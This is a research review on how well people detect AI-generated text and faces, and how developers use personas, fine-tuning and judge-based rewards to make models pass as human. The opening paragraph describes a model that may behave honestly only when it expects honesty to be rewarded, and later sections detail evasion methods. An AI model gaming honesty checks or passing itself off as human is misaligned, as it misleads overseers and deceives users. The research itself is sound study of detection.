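These results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. If the tendency extends to human judges, a checker who tests a model's honesty may learn only how it behaves when it predicts that honesty will be rewarded. Announcing what checkers look for could then change the model's answers during checks without making it more honest at other times.

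## Training models to pass as human, 2025–2026

The recognizable chatbot style seems to be mostly a side effect of training on people's ratings, but developers can also deliberately make a model sound human. They can tell it to act human, fine-tune it on human writing, or reward it when a judge mistakes its replies for a person's. An instruction leaves the model unchanged, and fine-tuning pulls it towards a fixed set of examples. A reward can keep changing the model as long as the judge can still distinguish its replies from a person's.

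### Telling a chatbot to act human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for people in conversation. In the standard version of his test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 284 participants, a mix of students and paid online workers, and analyzed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each.

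Every language model received a short prompt with instructions to convince the judge that it was human, along with background such as recent news. In some games, the prompt also included the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The d′ values below come from the formula for pairs given earlier.

| Chatbot | How often judges picked it as the human | Judges' implied d′ |
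|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 1.1 |

The persona doubled how often judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human, without any change to the model itself. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out for themselves how to do it. The 77% success rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites for GPT-4o also comes from an experiment in which the model had a persona.

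If judges couldn't tell a chatbot from a person, it would win half of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so judges were noticing a real difference but mistaking it for a sign of a human, as readers did with the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected. A judge who had learned to distrust the chatbot's manner might have been right most of the time. But whoever runs the chatbot could rewrite its persona in a few minutes, and the judge would then have to learn to recognize the new one.

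Many judges spent their five minutes on questions that a chatbot handles well. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about the witness's feelings, opinions or humor in half. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the models' training text is full of them. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a stock phrase for overriding a chatbot's instructions, but few did so, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges also tended to be right when they based their verdict on a witness not knowing something, since a chatbot has to hide how much it knows.

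Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use was consistently related to accuracy across the two groups. In an earlier public test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. The results may differ because each person in the newer test judged only four games, or because the persona removed the signs that regular users had learned. Russell and colleagues' expert readers judged whole articles, mostly in a chatbot's default style, whereas judges in the newer test saw a handful of short messages in a style chosen to hide the chatbot.

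Sharing a background with the other person may help more. Llama with a persona won 65% of its games against the online workers but only 45% against the students, who all attended the same university. The UC San Diego researchers suggest that the students could draw on shared experiences and details of campus life, even though they had given the models some of this information, such as the current psychology courses.

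Longer conversations have not clearly made chatbots easier to detect, though they should give them more chances to slip. In the five-minute games, judges did better against Llama when conversations ran longer, but the overall effect was small and could have been chance. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with Llama and GPT-5, which they used because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The typical conversation had 22 messages, and according to UC San Diego, models still passed. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people asked to tell a real group discussion from a simulated one succeeded 61% of the time, and longer discussions were no easier to judge.

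The result seems to hold outside English. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges chatting in Finnish gave the right final verdict in 17 of 36 games, gave the wrong one in 16, and could not decide in three. The researchers had expected Finnish to be harder for the model. With so few games, the true rate of right verdicts could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds.

*Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation. In the English part, listeners judged 87% of real speakers to be human, but only 26% of GPT-4o's conversations and 38% of those from the most convincing system. Even for that system, the implied d′ is about 1.4, so a chatbot that passes as human in writing may still fail in speech.

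### Giving a chatbot a list of tells

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a plug-in for Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. It instructs the model to avoid 24 patterns from the Wikipedia editors' catalog of signs of AI writing, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia's Guide to Spotting AI Is Now Being Used To Hide AI*. One instruction is to replace inflated language with plain facts, according to Creative Collaboration's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* (2026).

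News reports showed that the plug-in was popular, with more than 1,600 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within days, but they did not show that it fooled anyone. The closest test of that is the "humanized" batch in Russell and colleagues' experiment. Individual readers were less accurate on that batch, but their majority vote was still correct.

When chatbots stop using the words on a list, readers who rely on the same list are hurt the most. The reader in the earlier example knew ten words that chatbots overuse. If eight of them are on the list, the reader's hit rate falls from 89% to 36%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 2%. The two unlisted words still help, but the other eight now produce only false accusations, and a reader who doesn't know that chatbots have stopped using them will keep making those accusations.

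This puts Wikipedia's editors in an awkward position, because volunteers can share a catalog easily only if it is public.

### Fine-tuning on human writing

Fine-tuning a model on human examples tends to bring its habits closer to human ones, so it can remove tells that nobody has identified.

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested how well people could detect AI-written tweets on divisive subjects such as abortion and Brexit. GPT-4o wrote the AI tweets, both before and after it was fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets on other subjects. The human tweets all dated from before March 2022, so that few could be AI-written. When 250 people sorted tweets into AI and human, their accuracy was 61.2% with the original model and 53.9% with the fine-tuned one. Assuming no response bias, d′ fell from about 0.6 to 0.2.

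The table shows some of the changes. A value of 0 means no difference between AI and human posts, and +1 would mean every AI post had more of the feature than every human post.

| Feature | Original GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | +0.92 | +0.05 |
| Length | +0.60 | +0.08 |
| Contractions | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | +0.11 |
| Hashtags | +0.26 | −0.29 |
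| Capital letters relative to lowercase | −0.15 | −0.18 |

Most of the differences nearly vanished, but the model went from using too many hashtags to using too few, and it still used slightly too few capitals. A detector that Dawkins and colleagues trained on the fine-tuned model's posts was still right 71.6% of the time, down from 99.9% for the original model. By the argument given earlier, the total variation distance (TV) between the fine-tuned model's posts and the human ones was at least 0.43. People's hit rate and false-alarm rate differed by only about 0.08.

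A detector trained on the original GPT-4o's posts was right 50% of the time on posts from the fine-tuned version, no better than guessing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had the same accuracy. A person who has learned to recognize ChatGPT may also fail when someone fine-tunes it privately, since there are no labeled examples of the new style to learn from.

Reading a whole account instead of one post would help, but less than before. Under the assumptions of the earlier majority-vote example, a reader who judges 61.2% of single posts correctly needs about 50 posts to judge the account correctly 95% of the time. At 53.9% accuracy, the reader needs about 440. Correlated errors would raise both numbers.

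Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, did something similar with fiction and literary nonfiction. Writers from leading American graduate programs and three chatbots each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors and had it write new passages. Twenty-eight of the trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared AI and human passages without knowing which was which. The published odds ratios imply that they chose the AI passage this often:

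| Readers and question | Chatbots with instructions and examples | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Nobody asked these readers which passage a machine had written, so the evidence on detection comes from software. Pangram, the most accurate detector in Russell and colleagues' experiment, flagged 97% of the chatbots' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a suggestive report in *The New Yorker* that accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing, but it does not measure how well people can detect them.

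Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less the trained writers liked it, and clichés accounted for part of that dislike. General readers did not mark such passages down. This suggests that the effect of preference training on tells depends on whose preferences developers use. Training on the trained writers' choices would probably remove the chatbot style from a model, whereas training on general readers' choices would probably do little to remove it.

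### Rewarding a chatbot for passing as human

Fine-tuning stops at the examples. With a reward, the model tries out replies of its own and learns which ones a judge accepts.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, built such a reward from Jones and Bergen's transcripts. In the 557 games they kept, after dropping the shortest conversations, the judges had picked out the human 54.6% of the time. GPT-5 read the same conversations and listed features that seemed to separate people from chatbots. The researchers boiled these down to 16 traits, such as brief, casual replies and small typos, and fitted a weight to each one:

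human-likeness score = sum of (rating of each trait × its weight) + a constant

This score sorted human from AI witnesses with 77% accuracy, so the conversations contained a lot of evidence that the judges had missed or misread. It also distinguished people from a chatbot fairly well in a set of medical conversations that were not used to build the score.

Hasan and colleagues then trained several models to prefer replies with higher scores, and tested one of them on people. Sixty-nine participants played a doctor, chatted with two AI patients at a time and said which seemed more human. The trained model won 61.8% of its comparisons, its untrained version won 53.6%, and GPT-4o-mini won 34.3%. The participants compared chatbots only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained model could pass for a person. After training, the model's replies also varied less on several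 traits, including brevity, so someone who talked to many of these patients might notice the similarity and use it to detect them.

Wang and colleagues, whose method is called Turing-RL, compared the model's replies directly with real ones. They wanted a small language model to imitate particular people, using records of what those people had written to chatbots or on Reddit. They first fine-tuned it on real replies. Then, for each new message, the model wrote four replies of its own. A judge saw some of the person's earlier messages, the person's real reply and one of the model's, in random order. It gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is much more likely to be the person's) to 7 (the model's reply is much more likely to be). The reward was:

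r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

If the four replies score 2, 4, 5 and 7, their rewards are 0.17, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67, which average 0.50. Training makes replies like the last two more probable and replies like the first less probable, and it does not change the probability of the second. A separate penalty on replies much longer or shorter than the real one directly removed length as a tell.

Another language model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged the model's replies during training. Training used no human judgments of those replies, and people took part only in the final test.

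Wang and colleagues added the "min" in the formula to cap the reward and prevent reward hacking. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Without the cap, a 7 would earn the full reward of 1, and the model would gain by exaggerating whatever the judge associated with people. A reply that the judge cannot tell from the real one scores 4 and earns 0.50, so the model still does better by seeming slightly more human than the person.

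For the final test, 360 people read a user's earlier messages and chose which of two replies that user had written. Each figure below comes from 600 judgments and has a margin of error of about 4 to 6 percentage points.

| Version of the model | Chosen over the real reply, chat | Chosen over the real reply, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real replies only | 49% | 41% |
| Also rewarded for matching the content of the real reply | 50% | 52% |
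| Also rewarded for passing as the person (Turing-RL) | 57% | 50% |

On chat, fine-tuning alone reduced people to guessing, and the Turing reward pushed their accuracy below chance. On Reddit, the Turing reward clearly improved on fine-tuning, but matching content worked just as well. Wang and colleagues treat the human results as a check on broad trends, especially for Reddit, where they found the task harder for participants.

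Size and general ability did not make up for a lack of this training. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B were far more capable than the model Wang and colleagues trained, but they tended to write wordy, hedged replies that sounded like an assistant.

The most important result for human judges is that a generator trained to fool a language model also fooled people. Early GANs could fool software with images that people easily rejected, and HumanGAN needed thousands of listeners' answers to learn about a single vowel. A language model from 2026 is apparently close enough to a human judge that developers can train against it instead. If so, the number of judgments people can supply no longer limits how fast a generator improves.

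A second software judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the training, was usually better than the participants at identifying the real reply. Like them, it did worst against Turing-RL's replies.

### When the target is not a person

Training a model to pass as someone else can teach it more than style if the judge considers more than style. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, a small student model answered questions in four subjects, and a much stronger teacher model estimated the probability that it had written each answer itself. The student's reward was the logarithm of that probability. The student received neither correct answers nor labels showing which of its own were right.

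Its accuracy on new questions nevertheless rose by 12.4 percentage points in commonsense reasoning, 13.0 in mathematics, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 in database queries. To find out why, the researchers took correct answers and either made them wrong with a minimal edit or added a line that changed only the style. Making an answer wrong changed the reward about two to eight times as much as adding the line did. The teacher apparently identified its own answers partly by their correctness.

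This failed with a different teacher, GPT-5 Mini, which classified 85% of the student's mathematics answers as its own at the start, leaving little to learn. During training that share rose to 88%, while measured accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. The student had started using a format that the grading program did not accept, and the reward did not discourage this.

The same reward would have a different effect if a model were trained to pass as a person. Jones and Bergen's judges correctly treated gaps in a witness's knowledge as a sign that the witness was human, so a chatbot rewarded for passing would get more reward by withholding answers it could give. That might make it harder to recognize as a machine and less useful for answering questions. Training for correctness avoids this conflict, but it doesn't reward a model for sounding like a person.

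### Imitating someone the judge knows

The people who judged Turing-RL did not know the users it imitated and had only just read a sample of their messages. Acquaintances were harder to fool in *Individual Turing Test* (2026), in which language models imitated one person's private messages. Five strangers picked some of the simulated replies as genuine at least as often as the real ones, but seven acquaintances, who knew how the person wrote, picked the real ones most.

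In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that could look up ten years of one researcher's messages. The researcher's friends and colleagues chatted with two partners at once and had to say which was the real person. They picked the researcher over the chatbot in 13 of 20 rounds. When another friend imitated the researcher in the researcher's absence, they picked the chatbot in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs clearly from chance, and 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 43% to 82%. The game also barred personal questions off the assigned topic, such as what someone gave a friend for their last birthday, which may be the best kind to ask outside an experiment.

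### Which tells remain

A generator can defeat a detector either by imitating human writing or by training against that detector. Imitation shrinks differences of all kinds, including ones that no current judge uses. Dawkins and colleagues reduced GPTZero to chance accuracy without trying to evade it. Training against a judge removes only the differences that judge responds to, as with HumanGAN's vowels. A new detector, or a person who looks for something else, should therefore have a better chance against a generator trained only to beat an old detector. Turing-RL combines both methods, since it starts from a model fine-tuned on real replies and includes a small penalty for drifting from that model.

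Wording is the easiest sign of AI writing to remove. Fine-tuning brought the use of emojis, contractions and clichés close to human levels, and even a persona prompt can replace an assistant's polished style with slang.

Content has been tested less than style, because in both fine-tuning experiments the researchers largely told the model what to say. Dawkins and colleagues supplied the topic and stance of a real tweet, and Chakrabarty and colleagues supplied a detailed description of a real author's passage. Turing-RL's model had to generate its own content. In one chat example that Wang and colleagues print, the real user changed the subject, while every model stayed on the previous one. This is only one example, but other research also suggests that opinions are harder to copy than style. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning is better at capturing a person's everyday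 chat style, while systems that look up old messages are better at capturing the person's opinions. They also cite a set of 19 experiments in which simulated "twins", each built from more than 500 of a person's survey answers, gave responses that correlated only 0.20 with that person's own.

Consistency across many texts may be the sign of AI writing that lasts longest, because almost all of this training and testing used single tweets, single replies or passages of a few hundred words. Rewarding a model for one reply at a time does not stop it from making the same joke in every conversation. The software detectors that Rivera Soto and colleagues tested needed only five blog posts to detect disguised AI text. It is less certain that people can do the same. Jones and Bergen's judges saw about 22 messages per conversation in the long games, which was not enough to identify the AI.

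## Training people to detect AI output, 2021–2026

Regular chatbot users learned to recognize AI prose without training, but most people never get that much practice with labeled examples. Researchers have therefore tried to teach detection directly, in sessions of a few minutes to about an hour. Most of these courses have used faces from StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3, GANs from 2020 and 2021. As with Rehman and colleagues' course, people's judgments of real faces help show whether they got better at telling real faces from fake ones or just called more faces fake.

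### Pointing out visible flaws

The simplest kind of course shows people typical mistakes in AI images. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a five-minute version on 664 participants, including 283 *super-recognizers*, people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces. Trainees saw six StyleGAN3 faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth. They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each one, and looked at the six flawed faces again. In the main test, participants saw real and fake faces one at a time, for up to ten seconds each.

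| Group | Fake faces caught | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical viewers, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Typical viewers, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Trained people were better at telling fake faces from real ones, but they were also more likely to call a face fake. Untrained typical viewers did worse than chance because the fake faces looked more real to them than the real ones did, and training only brought them up to chance. The figures imply that typical viewers wrongly flagged about 47% of real faces without training and slightly more than half with it. Super-recognizers could tell the faces apart after training, and the share of real faces they wrongly flagged stayed a little below 40%.

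A second test showed viewers a real face and a fake one side by side, so they could not raise their scores just by answering "fake" more often. Typical viewers picked the fake 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, while super-recognizers picked it 54% of the time without training and 64% with it. Training therefore did make viewers better at telling fake faces from real ones, but the earlier rise from 31% to 51% greatly overstates the gain for typical viewers.

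Gray and colleagues recruited the trained groups separately rather than assigning people to training at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Trained people also spent nearly twice as long on each face, which may account for part of the improvement. Gray and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Bray and colleagues that found no clear benefit from three other short courses, one of which repeated its advice throughout the test.

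A course that shows only fake faces may teach people to suspect every face. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues gave 237 Americans two training sessions and tested them before, between and after the sessions. One group studied flaws in fake faces. Another saw real faces followed by a fake one of the same race and gender, to show roughly how a generator learns from photographs. A third did both.

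After the first session, detection of fake faces rose from 52% to 71% across the three groups, while accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59%. This implies that d′ rose from about 0.4 to 0.8. The second session did not raise d′ further. Between the last two tests, accuracy on real faces fell by five points in the group that had seen only fakes and by about one point in each of the other two. Because every group received training, practice with the test may explain some of the early gain.

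One course made people less likely to mistake real images for AI output. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), an expert gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute talk on flaws in images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The expert showed 50 AI images and 7 real ones and warned against relying on any single clue. Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, which implies a gain of only about 4 points on AI images.

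With so few analysts, the true gain on real images could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points. Half of the analysts judged one set of images before the talk and another afterwards, and the other half judged the sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't explain the result. Practice might explain some of the gain, because every analyst heard the talk and there was no comparison group.

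### Overall impressions of a face

AI faces can also differ from real ones as a whole, even without a visible mistake. Psychologists describe faces as points in a *face-space*, which has a dimension for each way that faces vary and the average face at its center. A generator learns from a large collection of photographs in which unusual features are rare. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that generated faces therefore tend towards the average. An ideal GAN would avoid this, but actual GANs are imperfect.

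Small shortfalls in variation can add up across features. Suppose faces vary independently on 50 features and a generator reproduces 90% of the natural spread in each. A judge who measured only one feature could classify at most about 53% of faces correctly, while one who measured each face's distance from the average across all 50 could classify about 70%.

In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues used face-recognition software to confirm that AI faces lie closer to the center of face-space. Super-recognizers, unlike other people, were more likely to call these central faces AI. This may explain why Gray and colleagues' training helped super-recognizers about as much as typical viewers, since super-recognizers had not been relying on visible flaws. Their advantage without training is small, though. In *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, Dolan (2026) reports that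 36 untrained super-recognizers classified 57% of faces correctly, and 89 other motivated participants 51%.

Most people can see the qualities that distinguish AI faces from real ones but misinterpret them. They tend to think a well-proportioned face is real and an odd-looking one is AI, when the opposite is more often true. Computer models trained on the same qualities reached 94% accuracy, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). People could improve just by learning which of their impressions suggest AI, as with the personal profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' study.

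Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) based a course on this idea in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. Forty-five people rated about 100 faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were AI but not how the qualities differed between AI and real faces, so people had to learn that from the examples. In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues say people can learn this with about an hour of practice.

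In one test, people tried to pick the AI face from sets of three faces they had not seen in training. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. Guessing would give 33% accuracy, so these results imply that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 1.7. If people judged single faces without response bias, the same improvement would raise accuracy from about 55% to 80%. Greater suspicion can't explain the gain, because each set contained exactly one AI face.

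All 45 people improved after the training, and a few came close to a perfect score. Their confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. Results from a separate group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation. A Canadian laboratory obtained equally strong results, and the training worked just as well online.

Even so, if 2% of faces were AI-made and a viewer with a d′ of 1.7 caught 70% of them, only about one in ten of the faces they flagged would be AI-made.

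A similar course from the University of Southampton, DISCERN-AI, takes 15 to 20 minutes and teaches people how to interpret their impressions of a face. It teaches that proportionate, familiar faces are more likely to be AI-generated, that memorable ones are more likely to be real, and that smooth skin and smiling are no guide. People also practice on examples. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments on the course, with 661 participants and faces from StyleGAN2. People did worse than chance without the course and better than chance after it. Their sensitivity rose, because they caught more fakes and mistook fewer real faces for fakes.

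### Retention and transfer

What people learn seems to last for at least some weeks. In two of the Southampton experiments, people who had taken a shortened version of the course still did better than chance 20 days later. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* retested 342 of its 524 participants five months after a course on visible flaws and found that their accuracy had not fallen significantly. Those who returned may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

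The evidence on transfer to other generators is thinner. Chen and colleagues used only StyleGAN3 faces in their course but also tested people on faces without obvious flaws from the older StyleGAN2. Their averages imply that detection rose from 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3 and from 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2. The gap between the two existed before the training and narrowed afterward, though the researchers saw the remaining gap as a failure of transfer. d′, which accounts for false alarms, rose by about 0.4 for both generators, from roughly zero for StyleGAN2. However, the two models are closely related, and the test applied training to an older generator, while people usually need to apply it to a newer one.

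Flaws differ a good deal between less closely related generators. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* examined 100 faces from each of five generators: three GANs, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows the share of each generator's faces that had each flaw.

| Flaw | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | GRAM-HD | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 21–50% | 21–50% | None | None |
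| Hair fused with skin | 21–50% | Over 50% | 21–50% | 21–50% | 1–20% |
| Overly smooth skin | None | None | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |
| Abnormal skin pattern | 1–20% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |

A different person labeled each generator's images, so some of the smaller differences may come from the labelers. Even so, someone who had learned from Gray and colleagues to look for a middle tooth would have found none in the GPT-5 faces. The Southampton course could even make people worse at detecting Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces, because it teaches them to ignore smooth skin. That is sound advice for StyleGAN2, but more than half of the Stable Diffusion faces had skin that was too smooth.

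Courses tailored to one generator usually produced larger gains than a general course in the same experiment. But outside a laboratory, people seldom know which generator made a picture, so they can't easily choose the right course.

Dawel and colleagues suggest that overall impressions may stay useful for longer than visible flaws, because the averageness of generated faces comes from the way generators learn. They have tested only StyleGAN3 and acknowledge that the clues may change with other models. Averageness may also be easy to avoid with a generator that follows written instructions, since a user can ask for a crooked nose or a lopsided smile. No study appears to have tested trained people on the output of a generator released after their course, which would be the most useful test.

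### Training readers

Training people to detect AI text has had mixed results. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and chose which one a person had written. They were randomly assigned to learn the answer after every pair or to learn their results only at the end. Those given immediate feedback became more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. As with pairs of faces, greater suspicion could not have produced this gain, because each pair contained one human text and one AI text. Many participants started with mistaken ideas about AI text, such as that its style is rigid, and the feedback helped correct them.

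In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner found that training made no detectable difference. They asked 252 people in the UK to judge the authorship of replies to medical questions, some written by physicians on Reddit and some by GPT-3.5. They trained people with annotated examples because Clark and colleagues had found in 2021 that examples worked better than instructions or comparisons. About half practiced on three replies, then saw the answers and notes on signs of AI writing, such as repetition. The others practiced on the same replies without answers or notes.

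This is weak evidence that such training can't work. Three examples are very little practice, and each participant then judged only three more replies, so the experiment could have missed a gain of several percentage points.

The subject of the advice made a much larger difference. People correctly classified 67% of the replies about back pain but only 47% of those about diabetes, whether or not they had experience of the condition. They described the AI replies about diabetes as more emotional and personal, and took this as a sign of a human writer. Each condition had only three questions, so the difference may come from those particular questions.

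### Pooling several people's judgments

Majority votes worked well for Russell and colleagues' expert readers. Dolan reports that Dunn and colleagues also got a clear improvement by combining the answers of eight super-recognizers. Combining typical participants' answers did not help, as expected when each person is close to guessing.

In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) studied pooled judgment in r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members discuss whether images, videos and recordings are AI-made. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to the forum's bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes a score summarizing the community's verdict, along with the answer if it has one.

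Elmas compared the community's verdicts with the correct answers for 285 posts from about a year up to April 2026. The community was right 72% of the time. It missed 24 of 119 AI items and flagged 55 of 166 real ones as AI, which implies a d′ of about 1.3 and a tendency to answer "AI". The items came from many different generators, and posters may have picked material they expected to be difficult.

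More opinions did not always help. Elmas also took a majority vote among only the commenters who explained their verdict. This vote was right on 65% of posts with one such comment, 45% of posts with three, and 85% of posts with four or more, though the last two figures come from only 20 and 27 posts. Commenters share a tendency to suspect AI, so two out of three can easily make the same mistake. They can also read one another's comments, and posts that attract many explanations may be easier to judge.

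The community grew more suspicious over the year. The odds that it would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. It also caught more AI items, although that trend was not quite statistically significant, and overall accuracy did not clearly change. Members showed no clear gain in sensitivity, even though they could see the correct answers to many posts. They may have been learning just fast enough to keep up with improving generators, but the data are not enough to tell, because the mix of posts may also have changed.

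A community can also look for evidence outside the item. Only 4% of explained verdicts cited an external source, such as an earlier copy of the picture, but 21% of the forum program's written summaries mentioned one, probably because one person who finds the original can settle the question for everyone. A developer can't remove this evidence by making a generator's output more realistic.

### An experiment in which both sides learn

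No published experiment appears to have let people and a generator adapt to each other over several rounds. Gao and colleagues ran a version with software in place of the people. HumanGAN and the training courses each trained only one side, the generator in HumanGAN and the people in the courses.

*Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a live game in which middle-school students voted on which player was an AI. On the first day, the odds of a correct vote rose by about 21% with each round. But the students had seen more of each player by the later rounds, so their improvement may not carry over to a new game. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) considers people and AI systems adapting to each other in turn, but it illustrates the idea with an imaginary television show.

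A two-sided experiment could work like this:

1. Judges study labeled examples of a generator's output and of human work, then judge new items without feedback.
2. Researchers make two copies of the generator. They train one on the judges' verdicts and leave the other unchanged as a control.
3. Judges study labeled examples from the newly trained copy. They then judge a mixture of human work and new output from both copies.
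4. Researchers train the adaptive copy on the new verdicts, and steps 3 and 4 repeat for several rounds.

If d′ rose for the unchanged copy but fell for the adaptive one, people would be learning, but the generator would be improving faster. If it fell for both, judges might be tired, or might have forgotten older tells while learning new ones, as happened with Gao and colleagues' detector when it was trained only on the latest attack. Researchers could also test untrained judges each round to see whether the adaptive copy had become harder for everyone or only for the people whose verdicts had trained it.

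The experiment would also need to control for quality. *Dual Turing Test* (2025), which proposes repeated rounds with a judge who does not change, requires both replies in a pair to meet a minimum standard and be similar in quality. Without such a rule, judges could identify the machine's reply by learning that it is usually the better written one. The generator could also make its output more human-like by lowering its quality.

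Researchers would need about 600 judgments of the adaptive copy's output and 600 of human work in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d′ from 1.0 to 0.7 between two rounds. They would need more if some judges were consistently better than others.

Existing experiments give a rough idea of how much each side needs in order to learn. These are the reported figures for three of the face and image courses:

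| Course | Time per person | Labeled examples per person |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | About 5 minutes | 16 |
| Kamali and colleagues, with intelligence analysts | 30 minutes | 57 |
| Dawel and colleagues | About an hour | About 100 |

To train generators, HumanGAN used 500 comparisons per round for a single vowel, and Hasan and colleagues built their human-likeness score from 557 judged conversations. Turing-RL used no human judgments of its replies during training. These tasks are very different, so the numbers don't show how many judgments a face generator would need. But even a small course can produce judgments on this scale. The 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 in their two tests, more than HumanGAN used in all four of its rounds.

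Every new judge has to take the course, so teaching 1,000 people with Dawel and colleagues' method would take them about 1,000 hours in total, and they might need a new course for the next generator. A developer, by contrast, can collect one set of verdicts, train the generator on them and then copy it with little effort.

A developer also knows which items the generator made and needs only people's reactions to them. Some of those reactions are public. The subreddit r/RealOrAI requires anyone who calls an item AI to explain why, so a developer could learn which details made people suspicious. Elmas considers the added risk from publishing a list of such clues small because most are already widely known.
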